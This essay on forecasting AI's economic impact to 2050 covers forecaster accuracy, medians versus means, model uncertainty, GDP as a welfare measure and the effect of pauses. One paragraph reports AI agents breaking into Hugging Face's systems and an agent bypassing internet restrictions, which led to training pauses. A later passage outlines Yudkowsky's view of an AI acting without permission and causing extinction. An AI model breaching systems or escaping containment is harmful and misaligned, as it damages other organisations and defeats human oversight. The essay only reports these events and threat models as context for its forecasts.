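Some verdicts on forecasts change within months. The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts. It found AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had suggested, citing spring 2026 figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and just under $20 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled by the end of July. The post leaves open his prediction of AGI by 2027.

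### How far to correct a forecast for 2050

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and often overestimated how quickly AI would change politics, public opinion and everyday work. Revenue is the main exception to the overestimates, because customers are paying for AI much sooner than expected. But revenue doesn't measure how much more those customers produce with AI, and none of the resolved questions above measured productivity or economic growth. Anyone forecasting growth in 2050 might therefore want to predict earlier dates for AI capabilities and later dates for their effects, though these two corrections partly cancel out.

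Benchmark forecasts have also become more accurate, from missing by a wide margin in 2021 to coming close on several tests in 2025. Today's forecasters already know about the earlier misses, so adjusting their forecasts for the 2021 errors would probably correct for them twice. The 2025 forecasters were also unusually optimistic about AI, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether the typical researcher is still too cautious.

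Adjusting a forecast for how fast progress has run relative to earlier predictions gives very different dates depending on the pace used. A median of 2050 is 24 years away from 2026. If progress ran 50% faster than forecast, as at the top of Cotra's range, the date would be 16 years away, in 2042. At 65% of the forecast pace, as in the first grading of *AI 2027*, it would be 2063. Each factor describes how one set of predictions did over a year or less, so we can't infer from either how wrong a different group will be over a quarter of a century.

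The case for widening forecast ranges is stronger than the case for moving forecast dates earlier or later. In 2022, actual results fell outside ranges that professional forecasters had been almost certain would contain them, and Steinhardt found that even experts who predicted well may have been overconfident about extreme outcomes. Unexpected developments also have far more time to affect a forecast for 2050 than one for next year.

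Questions that resolve later will only slowly show whose forecasts are better. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback and few good short-term indicators of long-run outcomes. One tournament question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about who is right for 2050.

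## How the uncertainties combine over thirty years

Small disagreements about growth rates compound into large disagreements about output. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 if it grew by 3.5% a year, the rate the median economist expected if AI progress was rapid. That is 25% more than the $43.7 trillion it would reach at 2.5% a year, the rate the economists expected overall.

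If the economy grows at an annual rate of *g* instead of *h* for thirty years, its final output is [(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)]³⁰ times as large. When *h* is 2.5%, one extra percentage point of growth makes final output a third larger, and ten extra points make it 16 times as large.

### Why the median and the mean separate

Take some invented probabilities: an 80% chance that the world economy grows by 2.5% a year, a 15% chance of 5% and a 5% chance of 20%. After thirty years, output would be 2.1, 4.3 or 237 times its starting level. The median is 2.1, because the slowest case has more than half of the probability. The mean is much higher:

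0.80 × 2.1 + 0.15 × 4.3 + 0.05 × 237 ≈ 14

| Years ahead | Median output (start = 1) | Mean output | Share of the mean from the 20% growth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 53% |
| 30 | 2.1 | 14 | 84% |

Output doesn't rise 14-fold in any of the three cases. Averaging the growth rates before compounding them gives 3.75% a year, which would only triple output in thirty years. Someone could therefore describe the same beliefs as a doubling, a tripling or a 14-fold increase.

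The mean also depends on the chance of 20% growth, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance were 1% instead of 5%, with the difference going to the slowest case, the mean would fall to 4.8. If it were 10%, the mean would rise to 26. The median would stay at 2.1 either way. Past forecasts can't show which probability is right, because no forecast of growth under advanced AI has reached its target date.

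The mean and median of forecast dates can also differ widely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean up by four decades. They could also answer "never", which can't be included in a mean.

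### Uncertain inputs and uncertain models

A forecaster can be unsure which numbers to put into an equation or whether the equation is right. Simulations usually cover only the uncertainty about the numbers. Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations of an intelligence explosion, for example, drew their inputs from wide ranges but all used the same model. If Ord is right that a singularity is highly unlikely, more runs of that model would not have revealed it.

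The two kinds of uncertainty add up. If *Y* is the growth rate and *M* is the model, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *M*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *M*])

The first term is the average uncertainty within each model, and the second is the disagreement between the models' central forecasts. Suppose, again with invented figures, a model with bottlenecks gives growth of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a model of full automation gives 15% with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the first term is 12.6 and the second is 39.1. About three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right, and someone who used only the first model would miss nearly all of the uncertainty.

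Some official forecasts have left out even the uncertainty about inputs. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) describes how the economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson compared their own long-run ranges for US growth with those of the Congressional Budget Office. The ranges for GDP had some similarities, which Müller and Watson attributed to two offsetting omissions by the budget office. It ignored uncertainty about its model's parameters, which makes a range too narrow, and the possibility that fast growth tends to be followed by slow growth, which makes a range too wide.

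### Why averaging models gives false confidence

Averaging many forecasts reduces error only as far as the errors are independent. If each of *n* forecasts has an error variance of *s*², and every pair of errors has a correlation of *c*, the variance of their average is

*s*² × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*]

The average of ten independent forecasts has a typical error about a third as large as a single forecast's. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average's error is 80% of a single forecast's, so averaging all ten reduces error less than averaging two independent forecasts would. Adding a hundred more forecasts with the same correlation would barely reduce the error further.

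Forecasts of AI share many inputs. The AI Futures Project's three methods all use the same forecast of computing power. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity and Aghion and Bunel's higher one both start from ratings of GPT-4's capabilities made by OpenAI researchers and others. If those ratings were wrong, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates for AGI is a stronger signal because it appears in several independent methods, though all of the methods have significant limitations. The methods seem less independent than that, because survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and the people who build timeline models all saw ChatGPT's release and the same benchmark results, and many of them read one another's forecasts. Their agreement shows that the news was hard to ignore, but is much weaker evidence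 that they interpreted it correctly. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to draw on a wider range of fields, including econometrics and the history of technology, and they value structured disagreement more than consensus.

### Slowdowns and wars

By design, many AI forecasts exclude disruption or deliberate slowing. Examples are the AI Futures Project's dates and the surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues' review largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, although they consider another "AI winter" (a long period of little progress) plausible. Tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause one. Karger and colleagues did ask for US forecasts that accounted for other trends and shocks, but a single growth figure doesn't show how much weight forecasters gave them.

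Some deliberate slowing has already happened. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The following month, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for industry coordination and global cooperation on the pace of progress. OpenAI then paused training again, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. But President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

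The effect of a pause depends mostly on its length. If advanced AI would raise world growth from 3% to 30% a year, a two-week delay would lower output in 2056 by about 1%, a one-year delay by 21% and a five-year delay by more than two-thirds. The pauses of 2026 were short or left other companies free to continue, so on their own they hardly change a thirty-year forecast, but they make a longer, coordinated slowdown easier to imagine.

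A war in Taiwan could cause an unplanned delay by stopping the growth of computing power for years, because factories there make most of the world's most advanced chips. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a two-year halt would leave it at a hundredth of its expected level, though faster growth later could recover some of the loss. War could also lead governments to spend more on AI. If the chance of such a conflict were 1% a year, an illustrative figure, the chance over thirty years would be 26%.

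### Catastrophe without warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, thinks growth statistics would give no warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Economists would notice a four-year doubling, since it requires growth of 19% a year. In a written exchange about this prediction (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky expected instead that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

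He argued that many obstacles keep world output close to its trend. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. An AI powerful enough to act without anyone's permission would not face this obstacle, but by then it could be too late to respond. He also argued that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology would have far less than 95% of the impact, since chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have had far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

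Yudkowsky and most economists both expected ordinary growth today, so it is not evidence for or against his view. Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast but is only about 0.06% of world output, far too little to settle his dispute with Christiano.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot extinction on the same chart as four growth forecasts. They oppose the pursuit of growth in rich countries, but their chart draws on people with very different views. The table gives world output per person in 2050, calculated from the growth rates used in the paper.

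| Path | Growth per year | Output per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, from Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% from 2028 | about 490 |
| Gradual full automation, from Korinek and Suh | Rising to 18% by 2045 | about 15 |
| Widespread adoption, from Goldman Sachs | 2.74% until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.8 |
| Modest growth, from Acemoglu | 2.19% | 1.7 |
| Extinction, from Yudkowsky and Soares | Falls to zero in 2031 | 0 |

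O'Neill and colleagues adapted these forecasts, and several of their versions go well beyond the originals. For example, they extended Acemoglu's ten-year estimate for the United States to the whole world until 2050, and they chose the year 2031 themselves.

The last row has little effect on average output, so anyone who cares about extinction needs to see its probability separately. Adding a 10% chance of extinction to the invented mixture would lower its mean by a tenth, from 14.2 to 12.8. Cutting growth in the fastest case from 20% to 19.5% would have almost the same effect on the mean. The median would not change.

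### What a GDP figure for 2056 would mean

Even a correct forecast of GDP might be a poor guide to how well people will live. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that the link between GDP and prosperity doesn't carry over to comparisons between possible futures, though he accepts that richer countries are usually better places to live and that long-run growth has generally come with rising prosperity. He thinks that if we compared two possible paths to 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

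The reason lies in how statisticians calculate real growth. They average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending:

Growth = Σ (share of spending on good *i*) × (growth in quantity of good *i*)

In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people value extra food less and spend more of their money on music. GDP growth is 3% when half of spending goes on quartets, and it eventually falls towards 1%. Measured GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented quartets, even though people have just as much food and also have music.

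If the quartets then disappeared, people would have only food again, in the same quantity as if quartets had never existed, but GDP would be lower. GDP therefore depends on the path the economy took as well as on what people have at the end. This would not happen if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same way at every income, but people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer.

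Advanced AI could make the problem worse by inventing new goods very quickly. Trammell still takes seriously the argument that GDP would explode if robots could build robots. He gives about even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate. If machines automate everything, his 25th to 75th percentile range for the peak is ten to a trillion times today's rate. He attaches no dates to these figures, and he thinks slow adoption and regulation could delay rapid growth by two or three decades.

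Trammell shows that GDP and prosperity could diverge, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. His argument is still a serious problem for averages such as the 14-fold increase in the invented mixture, because they combine GDP levels from different technological futures. The future with 237 times today's output need not be a hundred times better than the one with 2.1 times, and it could even be worse.

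The best defence of GDP is that the alternatives are harder to use. The Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, calls it a good starting point for measuring well-being because people value the things it counts, and notes that countries calculate it in a standard way. One alternative, in *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), infers welfare from how much money people require to accept a small risk of death, which should reflect everything that makes life worth living. Preliminary estimates suggest that Americans' lifetime welfare has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about twofold on a standard calculation. But one version of the estimate ranges from a nearly twelvefold rise to a fall of more than half, depending on the interest rate used, and forecasting the measure to 2056 would be harder than estimating its past.

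GDP also remains useful for narrower questions. A finance ministry needs to know how much income it can tax, whether or not that income makes people happier. Trammell himself tentatively grants that GDP growth might be a reasonable guide to how fast the world will seem to be changing.

### What people can do with so wide a range

The right summary depends on the decision. A pension fund that owes fixed benefits should check that it could pay them at ordinary growth, so the median and the slower cases matter most. An investor whose returns rise with output has more reason to look at the mean, but shouldn't rely on it, because extra money is worth less to someone who is already rich. If each doubling of output is equally valuable, the invented mixture is worth the same as a guaranteed tripling of output, far less than the mixture's mean of 14.

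Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for scenarios that are plausible and would have serious consequences, without waiting for agreement on their probability. Military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan this way. Safety rules should change as AI capabilities change, while help for workers can wait for signs of change in the labour market.

They also suggest deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a change of plan, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads, 26%, isn't the same measure, but it rose so quickly in 2026 that a government using this trigger might have to act soon.

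People can use conditional forecasts to decide what to believe once such evidence arrives. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%, and separately forecast the US economy of 2050 in that case. In 2030, people can compare actual AI progress with the rapid scenario and, if it matches, adopt the forecast made for it. That forecast will be less precise, because the economists' forecasts were much more spread out in the rapid scenario.

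The invented mixture shows how much one indicator could change. Suppose it has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if the world is on the path to 20% growth, a 30% chance on the path to 5%, and a 10% chance on the path to 2.5%. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| | Today | If the indicator appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 2.5% growth | 80% | 48% | 86% |
| Chance of 5% growth | 15% | 27% | 13% |
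| Chance of 20% growth | 5% | 24% | 1% |
| Median output after thirty years | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Mean output after thirty years | 14 | 60 | 5 |

The indicator is useful only because the probability of seeing it differs so much between the paths. A high benchmark score would be a poor indicator, since forecasters on both sides expect one. Forecasters would also need to publish the three probabilities before 2030, because afterwards they could easily claim to have expected the result.
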